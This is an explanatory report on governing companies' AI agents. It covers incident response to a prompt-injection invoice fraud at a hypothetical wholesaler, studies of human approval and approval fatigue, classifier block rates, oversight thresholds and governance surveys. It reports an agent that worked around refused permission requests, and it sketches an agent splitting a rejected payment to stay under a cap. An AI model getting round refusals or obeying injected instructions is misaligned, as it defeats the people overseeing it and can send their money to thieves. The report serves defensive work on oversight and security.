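The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) includes an example of how to divide the work of responding to an incident. An incident commander is accountable for declaring the incident and taking the model offline, while an engineer carries out both tasks and leads the technical investigation. The communications team informs people outside the company, and the legal and compliance team is accountable for what they are told. The example leaves out the department whose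 work the agent does. That would be a mistake at the wholesaler, because the clerk and the finance manager are the people most likely to recognise a strange payment.

Here is how the response to the £38,000 invoice might have gone with a plan in place.

A company can respond to an incident only once someone notices it. At the wholesaler, the supplier noticed and phoned to ask about the money. Microsoft warns that many companies do not yet monitor their AI systems for unusual behaviour and may first hear of an incident from customers or social media. Ordinary software often crashes or shows an error when something goes wrong, but the accounts agent did neither. The security team could set an alert for any payment that follows a recent change of bank details, though staff will start to ignore alerts if there are too many, as Ramp found. The clerk also needs a number to call, and the person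 who answers should be able to declare an incident.

The platform engineer then pauses the agent. Microsoft advises containing the harm first and investigating in parallel. The engineer hesitated because he didn't know what else depended on the agent, but he has less drastic options than shutting it down. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, suggests switching a misused agent to read-only tools and requiring approval for high-impact actions. Clinton recommends preparing three switches that differ in scope: one for every user's connections, one for particular groups and one for write access to a single system. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns that a company may shut down much more than it needs to if it can't tell how far an incident reaches.

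In the Coalition for Secure AI's example, the engineer consults the legal team before taking a model offline, which on a Friday evening could mean waiting until Monday. The wholesaler should agree beforehand that the engineer may pause the agent immediately and consult people afterwards. Pausing the agent doesn't cancel what it has already done. Its draft payments are still waiting for release, so the clerk must hold them, and any other agent it gave work to may still be running.

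The security and platform teams next revoke the agent's credentials, meaning its passwords, keys and tokens. Pausing the agent isn't enough if an attacker has copied a key, because the attacker can still use it from another computer. An agent often has a key for each system it connects to, whereas ordinary software may have only one. The security training organisation SANS suggests that companies work out how long it would take to replace every credential, and when they last actually did so. Uber's tokens expire within minutes, so part of this work is automatic. Revoking access is harder when an agent uses an employee's account, because cutting off the agent may also lock out the employee.

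The developers and the security team can now reconstruct what happened. They depend on the log because the accounts agent might read the same invoice again and leave the bank details alone, whereas repeating the input in ordinary software would reproduce the fault. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that the cause may be a combination of the text, the model's behaviour, the material it retrieved and the tools it used. The wholesaler's investigators would need the original invoice with its hidden line, the version of the model and instructions in use that day, and the full sequence of tool calls.

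Even a detailed log can omit information that investigators need. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) examines an attack on an agent application called GPT-Researcher. From the log, an analyst could narrow the cause down to the part of the program that retrieves stored documents. But the log recorded none of the many function calls that part makes, so the analyst could not find exactly where the attacker got in. Privacy rules can also leave gaps. Microsoft notes that AI systems often keep few records by default to protect users, and advises companies to decide before an incident how much to keep.

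The finance manager should phone the bank at once, without waiting for the investigation, because the chance of recovering a payment falls quickly. The platform team restores the supplier's old bank details, and the clerk checks the other payments the agent prepared that week. If the invoice stays in the mailbox, the agent may read it again on Monday. The survey of language model vulnerabilities recommends that companies quarantine poisoned documents, delete unsafe memories and, if necessary, return to an earlier version of the model.

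One successful test doesn't prove that a repair works. Microsoft repairs its own AI systems in stages and keeps monitoring them after each one. It tries to reduce the harm within the first hour, looks for related problems over the next day, and then fixes the source. The wholesaler could remove the agent's permission to edit supplier records on Friday night, search the week's invoices for hidden text on Saturday, and test the repaired agent before turning it back on.

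The legal department decides whom the company must tell, and whoever normally deals with suppliers can make the calls. The supplier needs to know that its payment went to a thief. Other suppliers may be affected too, since the same agent handled their invoices, and the company may have legal duties if personal data leaked. The company may not know for days why the agent obeyed the hidden line. Microsoft advises being explicit about what the company knows, what it suspects and what it is doing about each. This seems sensible, especially when the cause may never be fully clear.

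### Finding the agents at Lowe's

All of this assumes that the company knows which agents it has. Chandhu Nair, who leads data, AI and innovation at the American home improvement retailer Lowe's, said at a conference in late 2025 that agents are fairly easy to build and that Lowe's had many of them but no proper way to map them. Gerut (2025), in *The race to deploy an AI workforce faces one important trust gap*, quotes him comparing this to hiring many people "without an HR function". Lowe's was working out who might be responsible if an agent went wrong, and Nair found it "hard to trace that back".

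Lowe's is a large company with a senior executive in charge of AI, so smaller builders may well have the same trouble. A list of agents would help if it showed who owns each agent, whose rights it uses, which systems it can reach and which other agents it calls, because someone investigating a bad payment needs to know all of these. Uber's register covers part of this, because an agent that isn't on it can't get a token. As a quick check that any company could try, SANS proposes picking an account used by software at random and timing how long it takes to find out what the account has done in the last 90 days and what it can reach.

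Before he trusts an agent, Nair wants to know its identity and who is accountable for it, see consistent quality in its work, and have a record that explains when and why it made a mistake. The record depends heavily on each agent having its own identity, because if three agents share one account, even a complete log won't show which of them changed a set of bank details.

### How far to trust these accounts

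Companies choose what to publish about their agents, and many have something to gain. Anthropic and OpenAI sell the models and tools that their articles describe, and Stripe's and Ramp's posts advertise jobs. A company whose agent had leaked customer data would be less likely to write about the agent's design. Nair's remarks are valuable partly because he described a problem that Lowe's had not yet solved.

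The companies' figures mostly measure how much work the agents do. Stripe counts the code changes it accepts, but not how many later caused faults. Uber reports that its tokens add little delay, but doesn't report how often the system has blocked an agent from doing something it shouldn't. Ramp says that most of its early alarms were false, but doesn't give the rate or say how many real alarms the agent has since deleted by mistake. None of these companies compares the number of incidents before and after it introduced a control.

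They also describe very little incident response. Anthropic's story about the upgraded model is the closest to an example, and it ended with a useful fix. Block has gone further by publishing an account of an exercise in which its staff attacked its agent, but that was a planned test. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), the industry has no standard way to report agents' security failures. In August 2026 a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, proposed one that would require participating companies to disclose certain mishaps and keep detailed records of them.

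These companies also employ far more security engineers than most builders do. Stripe had its isolated machines before coding agents existed, and Uber could extend an identity system it used for thousands of other programs. The wholesaler has neither, but it can copy the cheaper measures, such as a separate account, draft-only payments and a phone number for Friday evenings. The published reports don't show how many companies of its size have done even that.

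## What studies of agent builders show about testing and human approval

Companies that build agents check them mainly by having people review the results. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that this works fairly well when reviewers have a few important decisions to make and enough time for each. It works badly when they have to approve many small steps in a row, because they eventually stop reading them.

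### What 86 deployed agents had in common

Pan and colleagues studied agent builders between April and November 2025. They interviewed 20 teams for 30 to 90 minutes each and collected 306 survey responses. Their main survey results use the 86 responses about agents in production or a pilot. Every question was optional, so the number of answers varies widely between questions, and some results are based on about 30 people.

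| Finding | Result | Answers behind it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent mainly serves the company's own employees | 52% | 67 survey answers |
| People check whether the agent's output is correct | 74% | 31 survey answers |
| The team tests without a benchmark | 15 of 20 | 20 interviews |
| The agent stops for a person within about ten steps | 68% | 60 survey answers |
| The agent retrieves confidential or sensitive data | 69% | about 29 survey answers |
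| Governance is the biggest challenge | 3% | 29 survey answers |

One of the 29 respondents (3%) chose governance as their biggest worry, a category that covered explaining an agent's decisions, treating people fairly and settling who is liable. Eleven chose technical performance, which mostly means getting the agent to work reliably. The 28 who didn't choose governance were more worried about something else, but they didn't necessarily have governance under control. The survey grouped security in one category with testing and connecting agents to older systems.

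People check the agent's work both before and after launch. During development, subject experts write sample questions with correct answers and judge the agent's output. After launch, the agent often proposes an action and an expert decides whether to carry it out. About half of the 31 respondents also had a language model grade the agent's work. Every interviewed team that did this also kept people involved. Two of these teams sent experts the answers with low confidence scores, along with a random sample of the high-scoring ones. The random sample is worth copying, since otherwise nobody would look at the mistakes the grading model is confident about.

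A benchmark, in this study, is a fixed set of tasks with known correct results. The 15 teams without one compared versions of their agents with live users, asked for feedback and monitored the agents in production. Four of the five teams that had built a benchmark adapted material they already had, such as logs and support tickets. Two teams spent months collecting and labelling data for theirs. Some mistakes take a long time to show up. The developers of an AI agent for insurance learned of its errors through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment.

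The furniture wholesaler is better placed to test its agent than most of these teams, because its finance department already knows how each old invoice should have turned out. It should use those invoices as test cases. Without a fixed set of cases, a team can't easily tell whether a new model has made its agent worse. Pan and colleagues found that newer models could break an agent's workflow, so that a team had to keep the old model running alongside the new one.

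### Why teams release to employees first

The interviewed teams said they started with their own staff as users because a wrong answer stays inside the company and usually does less harm, and because an engineer who understands the task can step in quickly. Agents for outside customers had tighter restrictions, such as fixed sequences of actions and required approval at critical steps.

This is a sensible way to find ordinary mistakes, but an agent that only employees use can still do serious harm. The accounts agent, for example, has no outside users, yet it reads email from strangers and prepares payments.

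The teams told Pan and colleagues that they put quality ahead of security, which they expected to get from the way they had designed the system. They described four kinds of design:

- Six teams gave the agent read-only access. One such agent investigates faults in live systems and writes a report, and engineers make any changes.
- Three teams ran the agent in a sandbox or simulation. A code migration agent works on a mirrored copy, and its changes reach the real code only after they pass automatic checks.
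- One team put a layer of its own tools between the agent and the live systems, which hides how those systems work.
- One team gave the agent the same rights as the person using it. The team said this was still difficult, because the agent could get around the limits when tools or documents had conflicting permissions.

All four limit permissions. They reduce the damage a successful attack could do, but they don't show how easily an attack would succeed, and the list doesn't include red-team exercises. A read-only agent can still leak what it reads if it can send messages, and it can mislead the engineer who acts on its report.

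A builder that relies on these limits should at least test that they work. For a read-only agent, this might take an afternoon. A developer logs in with the agent's account, tries to change a record in every system the agent can reach, and writes down what happens. The team with the conflicting permissions had found this kind of gap.

Teams also limit how many steps an agent takes before a person has to get involved, and 47% of the 60 agents took fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams fixed the order of the work in advance. For example, one agent always looks up a patient's insurance cover, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, and it can make its own decisions only within each stage.

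### How far the results reach, and what changed in 2026

Pan and colleagues recruited respondents through their professional contacts, social media and events about agents, several of which were at Berkeley. Most interviewed teams were in the Americas, and companies could decline to discuss their agents. Only five of the 20 interviewed teams built for internal users, so the design details come mostly from companies that serve other businesses. The researchers relied on what people told them and did not inspect the systems. They warn against reading the percentages as fixed estimates of how common a practice is.

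The main results also leave out agents that never reached a pilot. People who attend a summit on agents probably know more about testing than an accountant who builds an agent by choosing options from menus, so the typical builder may well test less than these teams did.

Some agents now run for much longer. According to jc-aiwiki, a wiki that summarises Anthropic's measurements of its coding agent, Claude Code, the longest stretches of work (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, while the typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* described leaving the company's newer models to run for hours on large tasks.

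New users let the agent approve all its own actions about 20% of the time, while the most experienced users did so more than 40% of the time. But users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%. This suggests that many of them stopped approving each action and instead intervened when something looked wrong.

A ten-step limit doesn't suit an agent that works for hours, because someone would have to stay available the whole time. These figures describe only one coding agent, though, and software developers can usually undo a bad change. The figures don't show that companies have dropped the limit for agents that handle money or personnel files.

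### How developers check an agent's work

Most research on approval also concerns coding agents, which companies often buy ready-made. The habits it describes probably carry over to internal agents, since people repeatedly face the same sort of request.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), speaking with each for about an hour in July and August 2025. All of the developers used agents for work at least weekly, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. They supervised agents in four ways. They set limits beforehand, such as a list of things the agent may never delete. They planned the task with the agent and split it into small pieces. They could watch the agent work, and they reviewed the result afterwards.

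Most developers never made a point of looking at the agent's reasoning while it worked, and those who did only skimmed it. The researchers think this was because the developers handed over small tasks that finished quickly. This is a little worrying now that agents run for longer, because developers may keep the habit of not watching even when tasks are no longer short.

Reviewing the result was much more common, but it was hard work. The developers found code they hadn't written slow to read, and each time the agent fixed something they had to check everything again. Some still read every line. Others had developed shortcuts:

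- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the changes, or the agent's own summary of them, for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject themselves. One developer released a feature in a programming language he or she had not known a month earlier.

Relying on tests seems the most defensible of these, provided a person has checked the tests. Trusting the agent with work the developer doesn't know well is the riskiest, since that is where the developer is least likely to notice a mistake. Checking only the plan would have failed at the wholesaler. The agent's plan for the £38,000 invoice might have read "match the order, then prepare the payment", with no mention of new bank details.

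### How people answer permission requests

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an agent stops to ask for permission. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others to see whether the same patterns appeared. They put the survey's permission questions to the 107 respondents who had noticed such requests or weren't sure whether they had.

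Of these 107, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. Some chose more than one answer, presumably because their approach varies by request. About a third said they had become less careful over time. The researchers think the true share is probably higher, since people were describing their own behaviour.

People do seem to notice some kinds of risk. In the survey, 77% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. Almost everyone was more comfortable granting read-only access. 62% said they would never let an agent reach sensitive data, yet Pan and colleagues found that 69% of deployed agents retrieve it. The two studies covered different groups, and it is also easier to refuse a request on your own computer than to object to access your employer has already set up.

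Interview participants gave the number of requests and deadlines as the two main reasons why attention slips. One participant said that careful checking defeats the purpose of a fast tool if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". A developer with three hours to deliver said they would read nothing, test whether the result worked, and ship it.

Reading requests carefully doesn't prevent every problem, because an approval can let the agent do more than the person meant to allow. One participant gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others too. Another participant refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued in some other way. The participant couldn't tell whether it was still keeping to the limits.

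Something similar could happen with the accounts agent. Suppose the platform team caps each draft payment at £10,000 and the finance manager rejects one for £12,000. The agent, still trying to get the supplier paid, might prepare two drafts of £6,000, each within its permissions. To stop this, the finance system would have to total the agent's drafts for each supplier.

In an experiment that Salerno and colleagues describe, rules that people wrote in advance blocked less overreach than either having people approve each action or having a model review the actions. Ting Yan had 113 people supervise a simulated day of an agent's actions, each using one of these three methods. The people who wrote rules mostly chose "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent was running, and then they approved most of the overreaching actions.

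### What the approval rates show

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Salerno and colleagues, the article reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's requests. By August 2026, Anthropic put the rate at 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. Most requests are for routine commands, and if two in every thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.8%. It is more useful to measure the share of dangerous requests that reviewers stop, which requires a test that includes requests the tester knows to be dangerous.

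In a test Anthropic ran, people blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), according to the website Hyrax. An automatic classifier, a model that judges whether an action is safe, blocked 937 (89%). People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% once they had seen 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

Anthropic published these numbers to explain why it was making the classifier the default for individuals and small teams, so it had a reason to make manual approval look bad. The people in the test may also have cared less about the files than they would about their own. Even so, the result is poor enough that a company shouldn't assume its own staff would do well without testing them. Enterprise customers still had to turn the classifier on themselves. A company that does so would still need tight permissions, because a classifier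 that blocks 89% of dangerous commands lets through about one in nine.

Users rejected an agent's plan 39% of the time, much more often than they rejected individual requests. Hyrax concludes that developers read plans carefully and approve individual requests by reflex. That is probably part of the explanation, but people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring another approach, while few care strongly whether an agent may list the files in a folder. Still, a plan gives the reader a single decision to make and shows the reasons for it.

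### Turning the clerk's approval into a real check

The clerk at the wholesaler approved 41 payments in one batch, and her screen showed only names and amounts. She could have caught a payment to a supplier she didn't recognise, or one for ten times the usual amount. But however carefully she read, she could not have caught the false bank details used in the fraud.

Showing her the account numbers would help only a little, since nobody remembers them for forty suppliers. She needs something to compare them with that doesn't come from the agent or the invoice. The finance system could compare each number with the one used for the last payment and show her only the differences, perhaps three a month. For each one, she would phone the supplier on a number already in the company's files, and she would have the authority to hold the payment while she checked.

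That is a much better use of her attention. It also means approving most payments in bulk, which may feel less careful to the finance manager, although the clerk already does this in practice.

The wholesaler could then measure whether the check works. Over three months, the finance manager might plant 20 false changes of bank details among the real ones, with a block that stops any money from leaving. If the clerk catches 18, her approval works as a check. If she catches three, she is doing about as well as the people in Anthropic's test, and the company should change the process before it blames her. IMDA's suggestion of tracking how often people reject an agent's proposals takes less work, but a low rejection rate could mean either that the reviewer is tired or that the agent makes few mistakes.

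### Choosing how much to review

No company can have a person check everything closely, so it has to decide which cases a person reviews. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this called Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY). It searches for the cheapest oversight policy, or rule for when a person steps in, that meets a reliability target. Most of the paper's authors work at Scale AI, an AI data and evaluation company.

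In the version they tested, the agent finishes each case and states how confident it is. The policy is a threshold. The company accepts answers above it and sends the rest to a person. The method works like this:

1. The company defines a correct result, sets a target and collects representative cases with known answers.
2. It runs the agent on all of them and records each answer and the stated confidence.
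3. On one part of the cases, it tries different thresholds and picks the cheapest that meets the target with some margin. If every review costs the same, this is the threshold that sends the fewest cases to a person.
4. It freezes that threshold and applies it to the held-out cases, which played no part in the choice. The policy passes only if the result is good enough to support the target after allowing for luck.

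The reliability of the agent and the reviewers together is:

reliability = (share the agent handles alone × its success rate on those) + (share people review × their success rate on those)

Suppose the accounts agent handles 80% of invoices alone and gets 98% of them right, while the clerk handles the rest and gets 90% right. Overall accuracy is 0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.964, or 96.4%. If the clerk is rushed and gets only 60% right, overall accuracy falls to 90.4%, even though the agent hasn't changed.

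Chatrath and colleagues tried the method on audits of hospital records, in which an agent answers questions such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. They ran 16 systems on 750 cases, using half to choose the thresholds and half to test them. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to people, compared with 29.6% for Claude Sonnet 5. Claude Sonnet 5's stated confidence better predicted its errors, so people reviewed fewer correct answers.

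The held-out cases also affected which systems passed. A system called GLM-5.2 needed people for only 10.9% of cases and scored 76.2%, just above the target. It still failed because, with that many cases, a system whose true reliability was a few points lower could easily have got the same score. Another system passed only by sending every case to a person, so it was hardly deployed at all.

The study's weak point is that no clinician reviewed the cases the systems passed on. The researchers instead assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right. They stated this openly and tested other values. When they lowered the assumption to 80%, the average share of cases needing review rose from 53% to 76%. Anthropic's 13.6% suggests that a company should measure its reviewers' accuracy, but it doesn't show that 90% is wrong, because reviewing a medical record at leisure is different from approving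 a command in the middle of a task.

The assumption matters even more when the target is high. If the clerk gets 90% of the invoices she reviews right, the wholesaler can reach 99% accuracy overall only if she reviews no more than one invoice in ten, and at that rate the agent has to get all the others right.

### How many invoices the wholesaler needs

The wholesaler can test the clerk and the agent together instead of making assumptions about her. It runs held-out invoices through the whole process, with the clerk working at her normal pace, and counts how many end with the correct result. A short calculation gives the number it needs.

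If a process is 95% reliable, the chance that it handles *n* independent invoices without a failure is 0.95ⁿ. This is 5.1% for 58 invoices and 4.8% for 59. A process no better than 95% reliable would therefore get through 59 invoices without a failure less than one time in twenty. This is the sense in which 59 successes out of 59 support 95% reliability at 95% confidence.

For 99% reliability, the same calculation uses 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at 299 invoices. Allowing one failure raises the required number to 93 invoices for 95% reliability and 473 for 99%. The company has to decide the size of the test beforehand, because otherwise it could keep adding invoices until the result looked good.

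The developers have 500 old invoices. They could use 201 to improve the instructions and choose the threshold, and keep 299 for the final test. If they used all 500 to improve the agent, even a perfect score on those invoices would be weak evidence that it could handle new ones, because the developers might have fixed its behaviour only on those 500.

A reliability of 99% may also be less impressive than it sounds, because it allows an average of four mistakes a month if the wholesaler receives 400 invoices. Four wrong cost codes would be a nuisance, but one payment to a thief could cost £38,000. READY can include a separate limit on severe losses, but measuring rare events takes far more cases. It would be better to prevent the worst mistakes through permissions and use the test for the ordinary ones.

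### What a passed test leaves out

The calculation assumes that the invoices are independent and resemble future ones. Fifty-nine invoices from one supplier on the same template may amount to little more than one case, and running the same invoice 59 times is no better. If the wholesaler starts buying from Poland next spring, its test won't have covered invoices in Polish and in złoty. Chatrath and colleagues say a result holds only for the kind of work it sampled, and they leave monitoring for such changes to later research.

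Attackers are a bigger problem because they don't send a random sample. If one invoice in 2,000 contained hidden instructions, there would be an 86% chance that none of the 299 test invoices did. Adding a few hostile invoices would help the developers find weaknesses, but the percentages still wouldn't apply to an attacker who can try different wordings until one works and then use it repeatedly. READY explicitly leaves security to a company's other processes. The wholesaler therefore also needs a red-team exercise, and should report the results separately from those for ordinary invoices.

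In addition, the method's only full trial used agents that finish their work before anyone reviews it. If a person can interrupt, correct or refuse an action partway through, that decision changes what the agent does next, so the company can't reuse saved runs to compare policies. It has to run the agent again under each policy. Testing is therefore most expensive for the long-running agents that people are least able to watch.

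Chatrath and colleagues say that a company must rerun its test cases after any material change to the model, the harness, the tools or the kind of work. Such a change can alter an agent's behavior. Anthropic's incident agent, for example, began asking another agent for code fixes after an upgrade. If only the target or the cost of a review changes, the company can recalculate from its saved results.

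Repeating the test takes more invoices than a small company might expect, because the first 299 become development cases once the developers have looked at the failures and adjusted the agent. The next test needs new invoices, and at 400 a month the wholesaler would collect enough in about three weeks. Someone has to set them aside before the developers see them, record the correct result for each, and keep the old model in use until the new one has passed.

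## What surveys of companies say about ownership, controls and incidents

Most companies in the large surveys have put someone in charge of AI governance, but only about a third have mature controls for agents. The share of organisations that have had an incident involving agents ranges from 8% to 98% across surveys. Most of that spread probably comes from differences in what counted as an incident and who was surveyed, so the incident rates are a poor guide to how well companies manage their agents.

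### Which department is in charge

The broadest figures on ownership come from a joint survey by Stanford University's AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey. The latest round, in December 2025 and January 2026, collected answers from about 500 organisations, none of them in China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) and McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) both draw on this survey, so they count as one piece of evidence.

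Respondents named the business function primarily responsible for AI governance, meaning the rules and checks on how the company uses AI. Stanford labels the two survey rounds 2024 and 2025.

| Function with primary responsibility | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Information security | 21% | 21% |
| Risk and compliance | 13% | 19% |
| AI-specific governance roles | 14% | 17% |
| Data and analytics | 17% | 13% |
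| Engineering | 10% | 8% |
| Legal | 7% | 6% |
| Internal audit or ethics | 4% | 5% |
| No function | 9% | 5% |

Responsibility shifted from data and analytics teams towards risk departments and dedicated governance staff. That is probably an improvement, because data teams often build AI systems and would otherwise be approving their own work. But there is still no single function that is in charge at much more than a fifth of organisations.

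Being in charge of AI governance is also different from owning an agent. At the furniture wholesaler, the security team could write the company's AI rules without anyone being responsible for the accounts agent. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) comes closer to measuring ownership of individual agents. The alliance, a non-profit that promotes secure cloud computing, surveyed 445 IT and security professionals for Zenity, which sells security software for agents. Only 15% said that more than three quarters of their agents had a defined owner, and 34% said that between a quarter and a half did.

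Nearly every organisation has a department responsible for AI in general, but few can name the person responsible for each agent. These findings come from two surveys with different respondents, but the contrast is large enough to take seriously.

### Maturity scores and written policies

McKinsey scores organisations' responsible AI practices on a four-level scale. Organisations at level 1 have developed basic practices, and those at level 2 are working them into their operations. Those at level 3 have all the necessary practices in place, and those at level 4 run a comprehensive programme and look for problems in advance. The average score rose from 2.0 to 2.3 in a year.

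McKinsey scored governance and controls for agents separately for the first time, and only about a third of organisations reached level 3 or higher. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) found that about 80% of companies lacked mature governance of agents. The two firms defined "mature" differently, so the difference between their figures means little, but both found that most companies fell short.

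Organisations that gave responsibility to a dedicated AI governance role, or to an audit and ethics team, averaged 2.6 on McKinsey's maturity scale, while those with nobody clearly accountable averaged 1.8. Naming an owner may well help, but companies that take the subject seriously are also more likely to appoint one and to pay for everything else, so the difference may not all be due to ownership. McKinsey found that organisations spending $25 million or more on responsible AI also scored significantly higher, and a company with that budget can afford both an owner and good controls. The 1.8 average also comes from a small group, around 25 organisations if 5% of about 500 had no function in charge.

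The share of organisations with no responsible-AI policy fell from 24% to 11%. These figures come from a question that asked what effect such policies had and offered "have not implemented" as one answer, and they exclude people who chose no answer. They still suggest that policies have become normal, but a policy written in 2024 for staff using chatbots may not mention agents. In the Zenity survey, 50% of respondents had at least partly documented a policy for agents, and 31% had formally adopted one.

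A written policy is also the easiest part of maturity to achieve. Stanford and McKinsey asked organisations which risks they considered relevant and which they were actively working to reduce. The listed risk closest to a misbehaving agent was AI systems taking unintended actions by themselves, which 44% considered relevant and 29% were working to reduce.

### The controls that companies report

The most detailed figures on permissions come from a second Cloud Security Alliance survey, this time for Token Security, which sells software for managing agents' identities. *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) found that 68% of organisations review their agents' permissions and 59% clearly document what each agent is for. Only 21% have a formal process for retiring an agent, and 19% are highly confident that they retire agents fully.

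Companies understandably neglect retiring agents because it seems like a minor chore. If the wholesaler replaces its accounts agent next year, the developers might stop the old program but leave its account open, with access to the invoice mailbox and permission to change supplier records. An attacker who found the old key could use it for months, and nobody would be watching an agent that the company believes it has switched off. A permission review might find the account if the reviewer worked from a list of accounts rather than a list of running agents.

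Respondents also reported that when an agent tries to go beyond its scope, a person must approve the action at 38% of organisations, the system must log it at 24%, and the system blocks it automatically at 11%. Approval can work well for rare requests, though the studies of permission requests suggest that it fails when there are many. Logging alone lets the action go ahead. That may be fine when an agent opens the wrong folder, but it would not have stopped the £38,000 from leaving the wholesaler.

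The reported share of companies that let agents act alone depends partly on how the question is worded. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reported that 70% of organisations let agents act without a person's sign-off. In the Token Security survey, 53% let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and had people review riskier ones, 24% kept a person involved in most tasks, and 13% ran agents fully autonomously. The 53% and 13% add up to 66%, close to Zorz's figure. This suggests that most of the organisations Zorz counted also have people review riskier tasks, which is roughly what the six cyber security agencies recommend.

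Zorz also reported that only 49% of organisations could audit every action their agents took. In a February survey of 300 business leaders by the security company Arkose Labs, only 26% were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident, according to *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026). Shared accounts make such proof harder. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey of more than 300 security executives by a company that sells identity software, found that organisations were relying on shared credentials, often with broad permissions.

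Testing gets much less attention. NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026) is an exception. NeuralTrust, which sells security for AI systems, asked 164 security and data leaders in August and September 2025 which protections they had in place for agents:

- 42% monitored agents' activity.
- 38% limited access according to role.
- 27% filtered inputs for prompt injection.
- 19% carried out red-team exercises.

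These shares look low partly because 46% of the respondents had not started using agents. If every organisation that ran red-team exercises was already using agents or trying them out, the 19% would make up about 35% of the organisations doing so. Even on this generous assumption, most of that group had never staged an attack on their agents. The wholesaler would probably find it more useful to know how many companies test an agent on ordinary work before launch, or again after a change of model, but none of the surveys reports this.

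In the Stanford and McKinsey survey, organisations that had had an AI incident rated how well they handled it. The share answering "excellent" fell from 28% to 18%, and the share answering "good" fell from 39% to 24%. Both reports present this as a loss of confidence. But only 8% of about 500 organisations, or around 40, had had an incident, so the 18% represents about seven organisations. The combined fall, from 67% to 42%, is large enough that it may be real, but a handful of different answers would have changed these percentages considerably.

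### Unknown agents and confident security teams

In the Token Security survey, 82% of respondents had discovered a previously unknown agent in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once. Yet 68% reported high confidence in their view of the agents they had. Since the 82% and 68% add up to 150%, at least half of the respondents both reported high confidence and had found an unknown agent.

Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), the press release for the survey, treats companies' confidence as contradicting their discovery of unknown agents. It may, but competent security teams could also give both answers, because a team that searches properly will find unknown agents and then feel more confident than a team that has never looked. The headline also overstates the answers. Respondents reported agents they had found during the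 year, which were therefore no longer unknown, and they could not have reported any they had missed.

Respondents most often found shadow agents in internal automation and scripting environments (51%), followed by language model platforms, including custom tools and assistants (47%), bought software with built-in automation (40%) and workflows that developers had created (40%). Apart from the bought software, these are places where a company's own staff build things. Shadow agents therefore seem to be largely built in-house, although the survey didn't ask who had made each one.

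Other surveys suggest that many security teams know they have little visibility into their companies' agents. Okta found that fewer than half of security executives could confidently say where their agents were, what they could access and what they had authority to do. In *The State of AI 2026*, a report from the data management company AvePoint, 21% of respondents did not know whether staff were using unapproved tools to build agents. Counts from logs and scans avoid some of the limits of asking people about things they don't know.

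More than four in five of AvePoint's respondents were very or extremely confident that they could prevent unauthorised access to data, yet 72% of the very confident and 62% of the extremely confident had had such an incident involving AI. Within this group, the more confident respondents were less likely to have had one. AvePoint suggests that confidence may be a sign of risk, but it gives no rate for respondents who weren't confident, so the survey can't show whether confidence is a warning sign or a mildly good one.

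### Incident rates from 8% to 98%

The most widely quoted incident rate, 88%, comes from Gravitee, which sells software for managing connections between programs, including agents. According to CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026), the research firm Opinion Matters surveyed 750 IT executives and practitioners in December 2025, and that share said their organisation had "experienced or suspected" a security or privacy incident related to an agent in the previous year.

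Later accounts describe the figure differently. Claw Times, a news site that took it from VentureBeat, gives the sample as 919 and states that 88% of enterprises "experienced" incidents, without mentioning that some were only suspected. Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026), a press release from March, also omits this distinction and refers to firms "reporting AI-related security breaches and data leaks". Those firms could include one where a manager suspected in October that an agent had seen the wrong file but never found out whether it had.

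The figure in CSO Online's headline, roughly 1.5 million agents "at risk of going rogue", has a similar origin. Gravitee's respondents had an average of 36.9 agents each. Gravitee multiplied this by 85,250, the number of American and British businesses with at least 250 employees according to government estimates, to get about three million agents. Respondents said that on average 53% of their agents were not actively monitored and secured, which gives the 1.5 million. A few respondents with hundreds of agents could have raised the average a lot, and an agent that nobody monitors hasn't necessarily done anything wrong.

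This table compares Gravitee's result with six others. The last column shows the margin of error each survey would have if it had questioned a random sample of organisations.

| Survey | Answers | When | What counted | Rate | Margin if random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitee | 750 | Dec 2025 | A security or privacy incident related to an agent, experienced or suspected, in the past 12 months | 88% | ±2.3 points |
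| AvePoint | 750 | 2026 | At least one of seven kinds of "breach" due to agents in the past 12 months | 88.4% | ±2.3 points |
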